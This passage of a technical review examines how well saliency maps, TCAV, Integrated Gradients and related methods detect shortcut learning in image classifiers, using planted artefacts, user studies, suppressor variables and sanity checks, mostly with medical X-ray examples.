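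For the known tag, the maps did reasonably well. For the blur on hand radiographs, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps hardly resembled the right answer even though the model relied on the blur. However, a table in the paper's appendix lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur model on the same task, under an abbreviation that the paper doesn't define but that seems to mean the same comparison. If so, the two tables contradict each other. The main table agrees better with the paper's text and with Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which maps also did poorly on blur.

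### Do the numbers support the conclusions?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. By their own definition, that conclusion requires high values. For the tag, guided backpropagation scores fairly high, from 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks. The other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or slightly above it. Taken at face value, these lower scores mean that the three methods' maps changed a lot when the model relied on the tag, even though the images had no tag.

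Adebayo and colleagues don't report what two normal models would score against each other, although they had five for each task and could have computed it. Networks that start from different random weights can produce different maps even if they learn from the same data. If two normal models scored 0.37 with the gradient, the shortcut model's 0.37 would mean that relying on the tag had no detectable effect on the maps. If they scored 0.90, it would mean that the maps had changed a great deal.

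Even a real difference might not help the engineer, because she has only one model and no normal one to compare it with. She would have to see from a map of an untagged hand that something was wrong, and structural similarity doesn't measure whether a change looks like a fault or just like a different hand. The conclusion may well be correct, but this measure can't confirm or refute it.

The claim about false alarms has a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues note that the normal model's maps had a similarity to g above 0.4 for every method, and conclude that the methods highlight the tag even when the model does not use it. But g is black everywhere except at the tag, so any mostly dark map will match it over most of the image. A fairer test would measure how much the similarity increases when the model does rely on the tag.

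| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, shortcut model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, shortcut model | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, normal model | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, shortcut model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

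On hand radiographs, maps from the model that relied on the tag matched it better than the normal model's maps did, by 0.09 to 0.21. On dogs the two models were almost level, and with the gradient the normal model's maps matched the tag better. An engineer looking at the dog maps would have had trouble telling which model relied on the tag. This comparison supports Adebayo and colleagues' warning about false alarms more strongly than the single threshold they use. But it doesn't show how brightly the tag appeared in the normal model's maps. Showing that would have required a measure like Zhou and colleagues' share.

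They also report that the false-alarm values are usually higher than the cause-for-concern values, as they are in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and method for the tag. They infer that the maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a defective model when the tag is absent. But both maps in the false-alarm comparison are computed from an image with the same sharp-edged tag. If the methods respond to edges, which a later section examines, both maps gain a similar bright patch and become more similar. The two measures therefore start from different baselines, so we can't use the gap between them to tell which kind of error is more likely.

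### Telling people what to look for

The user study is more direct evidence because it measures what people conclude from the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Everyone rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the earlier study. This study added a control group that saw only predictions.

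Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction and show the user those images.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
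|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are medians, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Adebayo and colleagues compared each explanation with the control group.

No group that was unaware of the shortcut gave the shortcut model a median rating below the middle of the scale, so the paper concludes that none of the methods was effective when people did not know the shortcut. But the median was significantly lower with SmoothGrad maps than without any explanation, at 3 rather than 4. People gave the normal model a 4 with the same maps, so they were not just more cautious in general. The maps seem to have made people less willing to recommend the defective model without persuading them to reject it. The 2020 study had much the same result.

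With influence functions, participants who hadn't been told about the shortcut rated both models 3. The explanations made people more cautious in general, which doesn't help them find the defective model.

Warning people about possible shortcuts helped less than one would expect. The SmoothGrad group still gave the shortcut model a 3. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV gives a score for a named concept, so a person who suspects the tag can check its score, while a person reading a map has to judge whether a bright patch is bright enough. But someone has to name the concept first. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints in hand radiographs, they found no significant difference between the shortcut model and the normal one.

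The medians are too coarse to support much more than this. The warned control group rated the shortcut model one point above the normal one, for no obvious reason. One-point differences between small groups may partly reflect chance, although the significance tests make this unlikely for the results marked with an asterisk.

### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also found the three measures hard to interpret, and showed why with maps they made up. They imagined a network that relies on a stripe to tell hearts from ovals. An ideal map for this network highlights the stripe, while an ideal map for a normal network highlights the shape. They compared both ideal maps with maps of pure noise.

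| Made-up maps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Noise scored almost as well as a perfect explanation on the known-signal measure. The false-alarm value for the ideal maps is even stranger, because it is 0.990 even though the maps being compared highlight completely different things. The dark areas these maps share explain their high value, but they can't explain the noise's score, because the noise isn't dark.

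The noise result also disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues, who compared two random images and found a similarity below 0.00023. The difference may come from how software sets the constants in the formula, normally A = (0.01 · L)² and B = (0.03 · L)², where L is the assumed range of values. Two maps of independent noise with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 each have a variance of 1/12. If L is 1, their similarity is about 0.005. If L is 255, the usual value for images with whole-number brightness levels, B is 58.5, which is far larger than the variances, and the similarity is 0.997. Even if this doesn't explain the disagreement, the same pair of maps can score almost anything between 0 and 1 depending on L. A similarity value means little unless the researchers also report the scores for unrelated maps and equivalent models under the same settings.

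Cardozo and colleagues train a classifier to classify maps as coming from a shortcut model or a clean one, and suggest using its accuracy as the score. The baseline is 50%, because the classifier can only guess if the maps contain no information about the shortcut.

The idea comes from information theory. Suppose half of the maps come from shortcut models and half from clean ones. The lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

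loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If both kinds of model produce the same distribution of maps, D is 0 and the loss is one bit, the same as for guessing a coin toss. If their maps never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. In practice the trained classifiers were seldom good enough to get near this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

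They tested this on two collections of artificial images, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional shapes). For each artefact they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the classifier on Integrated Gradients maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30, so the models and images in the test were new to it.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
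|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The classifier was right about 72% to 83% of the time on dSprites and almost always right on 3dshapes. The old measures hardly reflect this difference. For the square, the cause-for-concern value was 0.88 on dSprites and 0.83 on 3dshapes, even though accuracy rose from 80% to 100%.

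The "unaffected" columns are the most surprising. These images have no artefact and belong to classes that the artefact never accompanied. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing in such maps from 3dshapes to suggest a shortcut, but the classifier could still tell the models apart. A map can contain this information in forms people don't notice, such as a tiny shift in the average score or a slightly different texture spread over thousands of pixels.

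So the maps do contain information about whether a model relies on a shortcut, and the user studies had poor results at least partly because people couldn't see it. But a map isn't supposed to provide this kind of information. With the made-up ideal maps, the classifier scored 49.2% on unaffected images, because the stripe plays no part in a correct explanation of those predictions. It scored higher with real maps, probably because it was picking up side effects of training on data with the artefact. For instance, a network that can get one class right by checking for a square has less need to learn that class's shape, and this may change how it processes every image. Such side effects show that the two groups of models differ, but not what the shortcut is.

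Cardozo and colleagues also trained the classifier on 70 models known to rely on one particular artefact, a training set that an engineer would not have, and tested it on models with the same artefact. They acknowledge that it needs sufficient prior knowledge. To find an unknown shortcut, a classifier trained on squares would have to recognise a model that relies on stripes, and the results in the table do not show whether it would. The engineer with the knee radiographs could train her own sets of models with and without a tag only if she already suspected the tag, and then it would be quicker to paste one onto some radiographs and compute the spurious score.

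## Shortcuts that a map cannot show

In the tests with planted shortcuts, maps did best when the artefact was a visible object in the image, such as a watermark. Maps can miss four kinds of shortcut, each of which needs a different check: those that are not in the image, those with no particular location, those on the same pixels as the real feature, and those whose effect is masked by other features.

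### When the image does not contain the shortcut

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The network made the mistake because the square was missing, and Grad-CAM could not highlight a square that was not in the photograph.

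Correct predictions can have the same problem. If a network predicts "positive" when it detects a watermark and "negative" otherwise, the reason for a negative prediction is that the corner has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues found that their maps explained such predictions poorly. They suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is present and defaults to the negative class when it is not. Methods such as LIME are also limited because covering a watermark is easier than creating one.

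Integrated Gradients can mark an absent shortcut if the baseline contains it. In the two-feature model, the pneumonia score was 4t + 2o − 1. For an untagged radiograph and a tagged baseline, the tag gets an attribution of 4 × (0 − 1) = −4. On a real image, this would highlight the empty corner where the tag could have been. But someone has to include a tagged radiograph among the baselines, and the reader has to work out why an empty corner matters.

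*Feature salience* (2026) compares models trained on data where a watermark predicted the class, carried no information about the class, or never appeared. On test images without the watermark, the distribution of importance that the maps gave it was almost indistinguishable across the three training conditions. This held for all five attribution methods in the study.

Bacha and George's own method looks for the cause in the training images. It first scores how a training image affects the prediction for a test image. For each of the two images, it computes the gradient of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) with respect to the network's weights. The score is the cosine similarity of these gradients:

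S = cos( ∇L(test image), ∇L(training image) )

If S is positive, a small training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. If it is negative, the step would increase the error. The method then computes a map of the training image by asking how S changes with each of its pixels:

φᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is a pixel of the training image. To reduce noise, Bacha and George average this map over about 50 noisy copies.

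A linear classifier with two inputs, "sheep" and "square", shows why the map can mark something that the test image lacks. The classifier's loss gradient is the prediction error times the input, so for two sheep S is the cosine similarity of their inputs. If the test image is (1, 0), a sheep without a square, and the training image is (1, 1), S is 1/√2 = 0.71. The derivative of S with respect to the training image is 0.35 for the sheep and −0.35 for the square, so the square stands out as much as the sheep. The minus sign means that the training image would have been more useful for this test image without the square.

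In the experiment with the real network, the highest-scoring training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. The description suggests that every training sheep had a square. If so, any sheep near the top of the ranking would have had one, and the map was needed to show that the network was responding to the square.

Bacha and George also tested whether their maps pick out pixels that matter. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of pixels in an influential training image, trained the network on it for one step and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. Their evidence on shortcuts is weaker. In a second experiment, they added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training photographs of dogs, then explained predictions for ships with the same patch. The more common the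 patch had been in training, the more of the highest-scoring pixels fell on it. But these test images contained the patch, so the sheep example is still the only evidence for a shortcut that the test image lacks.

In the second experiment, the network kept recognising dogs without a patch until almost all the training dogs had one. An engineer who had only test images without patches might therefore see few mistakes to investigate.

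The method takes a lot of computation or storage because it needs a loss gradient for every training image. For ResNet-18, the network in the sheep experiment, each gradient has about 11 million numbers, so the gradients of 10,000 images would take up around 450 gigabytes. The alternative is to recompute them for each test image. Mapping the ten most influential images, with 50 noisy copies of each, then takes 500 more calculations, each of which differentiates a gradient. Influence functions, the older way to score training examples, need even more computation and often returned outliers when Bacha and George tried them.

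Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, had introduced the same idea for text. They say the biggest challenge is choosing which inputs to explain, because the artefact has to matter on those inputs. Their procedure ends with editing inputs and observing the effect on the output, because the highlighted part of a training example is only a candidate artefact.

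An engineer who has the training data can start with an easier check and make ordinary maps of training images. Those images contain the red square, so Grad-CAM can mark it. Bacha and George compared their method only with a map of the test photograph. Once she suspects the square, she can paste it onto photographs of cows and compute the spurious score.

### When the shortcut has no location or nobody can see it

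Blur, noise, a colour cast and the signature of a particular scanner can affect every pixel of an image. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes its images brighter by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this raises a network's pneumonia score by 1. If the network responds to average brightness, each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image gets about 0.00002 of the credit. A tag that covers 500 pixels and also raises the score by 1 would get 0.002 per pixel, a hundred times as much. The tag would be a bright spot on the heatmap, while the brightness would produce at most a faint, even haze that does not look like an explanation.

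Even a map that marks the right area doesn't show what is wrong with that area. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background of their images, so a correct map would have highlighted the background. A reader would still have had to work out that the model was responding to the blur and not to something in the background.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether maps work equally well for obvious and subtle artefacts. They trained groups of five networks with the same type of artefact in the same region but varied its visibility, for example by changing a watermark's font size. For SHAP, the share of the map on the watermark increased as the watermark became more visible. They found no consistent trend for the other combinations of method and artefact. So SHAP, which had performed best overall, was weakest on faint watermarks, which people most need help finding.

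A more direct test for shortcuts of this kind is to change the whole image and measure the output. For example, the engineer can brighten or slightly blur all the radiographs from one hospital. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes an automatic version for frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image. The program removes one band of frequencies at a time and ranks the bands by how much the network's loss changes. It then tests the network on images that contain only the top-ranked 5% of frequencies. If the network still performs well, it is using a narrow part of the information in the image, which may be a shortcut. The survey also describes a test for music classifiers that changes recordings in ways that should not affect the label, such as slightly adjusting the balance between high and low tones.

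Other shortcuts are hard to edit because people cannot see them. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, while clinicians generally can't identify the features needed to do so reliably. Suppose that most of the Alzheimer's patients in a training set are women, and a network partly relies on signs of sex. A map may correctly highlight the regions the network uses, but a radiologist will see only highlighted brain tissue, which is also what they would expect to see if the network were detecting Alzheimer's.

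Achara and colleagues designed their method, OSCAR, for such attributes, but it gives one result for a whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to each image separately, so an engineer who already suspects the model relies on sex could see which patients are affected.

She can also test the model on data that reverses the usual pattern, with more men than women among the Alzheimer's patients. A drop in performance would not prove that the model relies on sex, because the disease may look different in men and women. She would get stronger evidence by training new models with different proportions of men and women among the patients and comparing them on the same test data, much as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

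### When the shortcut lies on the real feature

A saliency map marks a place in the image, but several properties of an object can share that place. Suppose all the fire engines in a training set are red and no other lorry is. One network recognises them by their colour and another by their ladder and cab. Grad-CAM may highlight the vehicle for both, and people would judge the two networks equally sound. The network that relies on colour would fail on a yellow fire engine and classify a red delivery van as a fire engine.

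Pixel-level maps contain slightly more information, because each pixel has separate scores for red, green and blue. Suppose the first network scores each pixel of the vehicle as its red value minus the average of its green and blue values. The gradient is then 1 for red and −½ each for green and blue, which clearly shows that the network responds to redness. But a heatmap shows only one number per pixel. If the software adds the three gradients, the result is 0 and the vehicle is dark. If it adds their absolute values, the result is 2 and the vehicle is bright. Neither heatmap shows that the network responds to colour.

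Doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can use the tube to recognise patients who already have the diagnosis. Because the tube lies in the chest, a coarse map that highlights it will also cover part of the lung. A radiologist might take this as a sign that the network has found the collapse.

To separate two properties of the same object, the engineer has to change one and leave the other as it is. She could edit the images to make the fire engines yellow and the delivery vans red. If editing is too difficult, she can collect exceptions, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs before treatment. Inspecting the model's internal features can also help. If the images that most activate an important neuron all show red things, including tomatoes and postboxes, the neuron probably responds to colour.

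### When other features mask the effect

A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change. A shortcut can have such a strong effect on the output that a small change to it no longer makes any difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

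where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x grows from 0, f(x) grows at the same rate until both reach 1, and then f(x) stays at 1. Let x be the clarity of a hospital tag and f(x) the arthritis score. A radiograph without a tag has x = 0 and a score of 0, and a radiograph with a clear tag has x = 2 and a score of 1. The tag is responsible for the entire score, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero. SmoothGrad also gives zero unless the noise is large enough to push x below 1.

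Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Four steps are enough to show the effect:

| Share of the way from baseline to input | x | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by 2, the distance between the baseline and the input, gives the tag a score of 1, which is the tag's full effect.

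Other methods fail in the same way as the plain gradient. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM can give a relevant feature no credit when the output is close to its maximum, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) makes the same criticism of guided backpropagation. That paper introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, so that credit can pass through a neuron even where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues count layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that avoid the problem, but *Not Just a Black Box* shows that in networks built from ReLU units it amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, which for the tag would give 0 × 2 = 0.

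Integrated Gradients does not completely remove the problem. In a real network, the flat part of the path is rarely perfectly flat. If it makes up 90% of the path, nine out of ten gradients in the average come from points where the output hardly changes, and their small fluctuations can add noise to the map. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much these gradients affect the result, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) proposes computing attributions where the model makes its decision.

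Flat regions also arise when several features are each enough for the prediction, like the tag and the cloudy lung in the deletion test described earlier. Suppose such a model's score is t + o, capped at 1, where t is the tag and o is the cloudiness. A second model needs both features, and its score is the smaller of t and o. Sundararajan and colleagues use this second function with the values 1 and 3; here o is 1 and t is 3. The table shows how much credit different methods give the tag in each model, with a baseline of zero for both features.

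| Model | Gradient | Covering the tag | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough (t = 1, o = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both features are needed (t = 3, o = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gradient misses the tag in both models. Covering the tag reveals it only in the model where both features are needed, and Integrated Gradients reveals it only in the model where either is enough. When both are needed, the cloudiness is the smaller value at every point between the baseline and the input, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, even though removing the tag would drop the score from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is somewhat subjective whether this division is better than the Shapley value's equal split.

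The Shapley value detects the tag in both models, but computing it requires the model's output for mixtures of input and baseline that may look unlike anything in the training data. Each feature's credit also still shrinks as the number of redundant features grows. If a hospital's images differ in ten ways, any one of which is enough for the model, both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each difference 0.1, and all ten might look too faint to matter.

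To find a shortcut that other features mask, the engineer has to test both adding and removing it. If either the tag or a cloudy lung is enough for a high score, removing the tag from a radiograph with a cloudy lung changes nothing, but adding it to one with a clear lung raises the score from 0 to 1. If both are needed, adding the tag to a clear lung changes nothing, so she has to test the tag on cloudy lungs. If there are ten redundant differences, she can remove them all and then restore them one at a time.

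### Why a map in the right place does not clear a model

Developers sometimes treat a map that highlights the right part of the image as evidence that a model is sound. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). If the assumption holds, training a network to use the right region should improve both its maps and its performance on data where the shortcut no longer works.

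They built two such tasks from chest X-rays. In one, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick patients from another, and the test data reversed this. In the other, networks had to detect pneumonia, and a similar reversal involved whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. For pneumonia, the correct region was a box around the signs of disease. For the heart, it was a large circle that excluded only the edges of the image.

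The researchers compared ordinary training with several methods that use these regions. One shuffled all the pixels outside the region in the training images. GradMask penalised the network for large gradients outside the region. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's activations for the original image and the shuffled one.

To score a map, they selected as many of its brightest pixels as the region contains, then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the region by the number in at least one of them. For example, if the region has 100 pixels and 50 of the 100 brightest lie inside it, the overlap is 50/150 = 0.33. The table shows averages over ten networks for each method, with maps from Integrated Gradients.

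| Task and training method | AUC on reversed data | Overlap with the region |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Heart, shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Heart, GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Heart, ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia, ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pneumonia, shuffled pixels | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |

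ActDiff produced by far the best maps in the heart task but improved the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73. In the pneumonia task, it produced the best AUC and the worst maps. GradMask moved the pneumonia maps slightly closer to the region, yet the networks did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC across the individual networks in either task. They did find one in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in a corner, well away from the crosses.

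Ordinary training on heart data without the correlation gave an AUC of 0.93 with an overlap of only 0.42. The ActDiff networks, trained on data with the correlation, had better maps by this measure but performed much worse. The test sets differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the comparison shows that a better-placed map doesn't guarantee better performance. The circle around the middle of the X-ray still contains many differences between the two sources, such as brightness and contrast, and a network can use these without using the edges.

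The study by Viviano and colleagues is a limited test of map reading because it used small datasets and very strong correlations. They also acknowledge that their methods can't remove a shortcut inside the region. Finally, they measured performance on reversed data, where it can fall for reasons other than a shortcut. Bacha and George's sheep example avoids this last problem because they planted the square themselves. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal, as a developer would hope, even though the network depended on a square that was not there.

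A developer who suspects that a model recognises the hospital can test it, as Viviano and colleagues did, on data where the usual link between hospital and disease is reversed. A sound model should perform about as well on that data as on ordinary test data, regardless of which areas its saliency maps highlight.

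## Maps that point to the wrong cause

A map can correctly highlight something that has no place in a diagnosis, such as a hospital tag or an empty corner, and still lead readers to conclude wrongly that the model has learned a shortcut. Some maps also highlight features that the model doesn't use at all.

### Features that help without predicting the label

An X-ray machine's exposure varies, which makes some images brighter than others. Let y be 1 for a patient with pneumonia and −1 for a healthy one, and let n be the extra brightness from the exposure. The brightness of the lung is x₁ = y + n, and the brightness of an empty corner is x₂ = n. The exposure has nothing to do with the disease, so nobody could diagnose pneumonia from the corner. But the best model subtracts it:

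f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = (y + n) − n = y

| Patient | Label y | Exposure n | Lung x₁ | Corner x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A model that used only the lung and predicted pneumonia whenever x₁ was positive would be right about patients 1 and 4 and wrong about the other two. Subtracting the corner makes all four predictions correct.

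Statisticians call a feature like the corner a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the label, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. A 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others used such examples to show how easily people misread the weights of a linear model. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how common attribution methods score these variables.

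The gradient of f is (1, −1), so the corner looks as important as the lung. For patient 1, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 to the lung and −2 to the corner. LIME and SHAP also give the corner a score.

Looking only at the highest-scoring features doesn't solve this. In Wilming and colleagues' general version, the two features share only part of their noise. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the lung and the corner, and c is the correlation between the two, the best weights satisfy

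w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

When c = 0.8 and the lung has three times as much noise as the corner, the corner gets 2.4 times the lung's weight. Testing the corner by deleting it would only confirm the map, because the model performs worse without it.

The model does depend on the corner. If someone changes patient 1's corner from 2 to 4 and leaves the lung at 3, the output falls from 1 to −1 and the diagnosis changes. A map that highlights the corner is therefore faithful to the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, accept this, but they distinguish features that influence the model from features that are related to the label. The corner influences the model but is not related to the label. They argue that a method should call a feature important only if it is related to the label, because that is how people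 usually understand the word.

A shortcut has to predict the label in the training data, and the corner doesn't. For someone looking for shortcuts, this difference matters more than the dispute over the word. Neither the map nor an edit to the image can reveal it, because the map highlights the corner and editing the corner changes the model's output, just as with a shortcut. The engineer also has to check in the data whether the corner is brighter for sick patients than for healthy ones.

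Brightening only the corner can also mislead, because it produces an image the machine would never make. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that the output of such a model is statistically independent of the suppressor. When the exposure rises by 2, the lung and the corner both get brighter by 2 and the output stays the same.

A hospital tag can play the same role. If two hospitals have the same rate of pneumonia but one hospital's machine makes brighter images, a model could use that hospital's tag to correct for the brightness. A saliency map would highlight the tag, and pasting it onto another hospital's X-ray would change the score, even though the model isn't guessing the diagnosis from the hospital. Removing the tag from the training images could make the model less accurate. The tag is still a risk, because the correction will be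 wrong if the hospital replaces the machine but keeps the tag.

Some methods give a suppressor no credit. One of them, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the table above, all the columns average zero, so the covariance is the average product of the feature and the output:

lung: (3 − 1 − 1 + 3) / 4 = 1

corner: (2 − 2 − 2 + 2) / 4 = 0

However, Pattern can make the opposite mistake. If a model ignores a tag that appears mostly on sick patients, the tag will still covary with the output, because the output is higher for sick patients. Pattern would give the tag a score even though removing it doesn't change the output. It is better suited to finding features related to the label than features the model relies on.

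The 2021 study tested both kinds of method on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the classes was in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, was in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left, even though no pixel in the right half was related to the class. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets and computed each method's AUC for ranking the pixels with signal above the rest. With the strongest signal, Pattern's AUC came close to 1, while LIME's levelled off at about 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored the upper right corner much higher than the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor.

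PatternNet, a version of Pattern for neural networks, was among the best methods for single images. But its maps of single images closely matched its average map and hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain, so they described the dataset more than the individual predictions.

Haufe and colleagues believe suppressors are common in real data, and suggest lighting and weather as examples in photographs. They don't estimate how often a suppressor causes a bright patch on a real map.

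### Maps that follow the image instead of the model

Haufe and colleagues note that researchers often find saliency maps similar to the output of a simple edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. They also cite a controlled experiment in which attribution methods favoured conspicuous parts of the image, including features that were absent when the model was trained. A hospital tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so it could be bright on such a map whether or not the model uses it. This may explain some of the false alarms in the tests with planted shortcuts.

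*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and others, introduced a test for this problem. The researchers make a map of a trained network, replace the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and make the map again. They then randomise the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random. This erases what the network learned, so if the map still looks like the original, it can't reveal much about that learning. A second test compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels.

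Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) reports that only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the tasks in these experiments influenced the results. For a handwritten digit on a black background, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. If the digit covers 100 of the image's 784 pixels, 87% of the map is the same for any network. The two maps both look like the digit because there is nothing else in the image to highlight, so their similarity is not good evidence that the method ignores the model.

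Binder and colleagues (2023) object to testing saliency maps by randomising a network from the top down. The lower layers keep their trained weights at first, and their strongest activations are likely to dominate the output even after the layers above are randomised. For example, if two units have activations of 10 and 1 and the random weights above them are 0.3 and −0.5, their contributions are 3 and −0.5. With new random weights of −0.4 and 0.6, the contributions are −4 and 0.6. The first unit matters more in both cases, so a correct map should highlight the part of the image that activates it both times. Binder and colleagues also point out that uninformative maps can easily pass the test. A method that returned new random noise each time would get an excellent score, because its map would change completely after every change to the network.

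These objections weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but an engineer can still use it to check a single suspicion. If she randomises all the weights of her network and the tag stays just as bright, its brightness on the original map is no evidence that the model relies on it. If the tag goes dark, the map depends on the weights in some way, but it may still be wrong.

### When the model's rule involves several objects

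Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can identify what a model uses in an image that also contains things the model ignores. They made black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: the letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They labelled the images by seven rules and trained a network on each. One simple rule made an image positive if it contained the large box, and a more complex rule required both boxes. Four other rules were conditional. For example, the letter mattered only in images without the large box. A real model would follow a conditional rule if it used a shortcut when one was available and otherwise looked at the object itself.

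The networks were almost always right on new images with every combination of objects, so Kim and colleagues could be confident that the networks followed the intended rules. For each map, the researchers computed the shares of the score on the relevant and irrelevant objects, and counted the map as a success if the relevant share was above 50%.

For the simple rules, most methods reached this threshold on average. The gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not, although the gradient had passed the randomisation test. Adding irrelevant objects to the image lowered the relevant share for every method, even though the rule stayed the same.

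The methods did much worse on the complex rules. Only one, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded on every combination of objects for any complex rule, and that was the rule that required both boxes. Under one conditional rule, the small box decided the class if the large box was present, and the letter decided it otherwise. Most methods succeeded on images that had only the small box, where the letter decided the class, but all of them failed on images with the large box.

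Integrated Gradients was one of the better methods overall, but it highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a person could not have worked out from its maps which rule a network followed. In some examples the large box looked most important even though the network ignored it. Results were even worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

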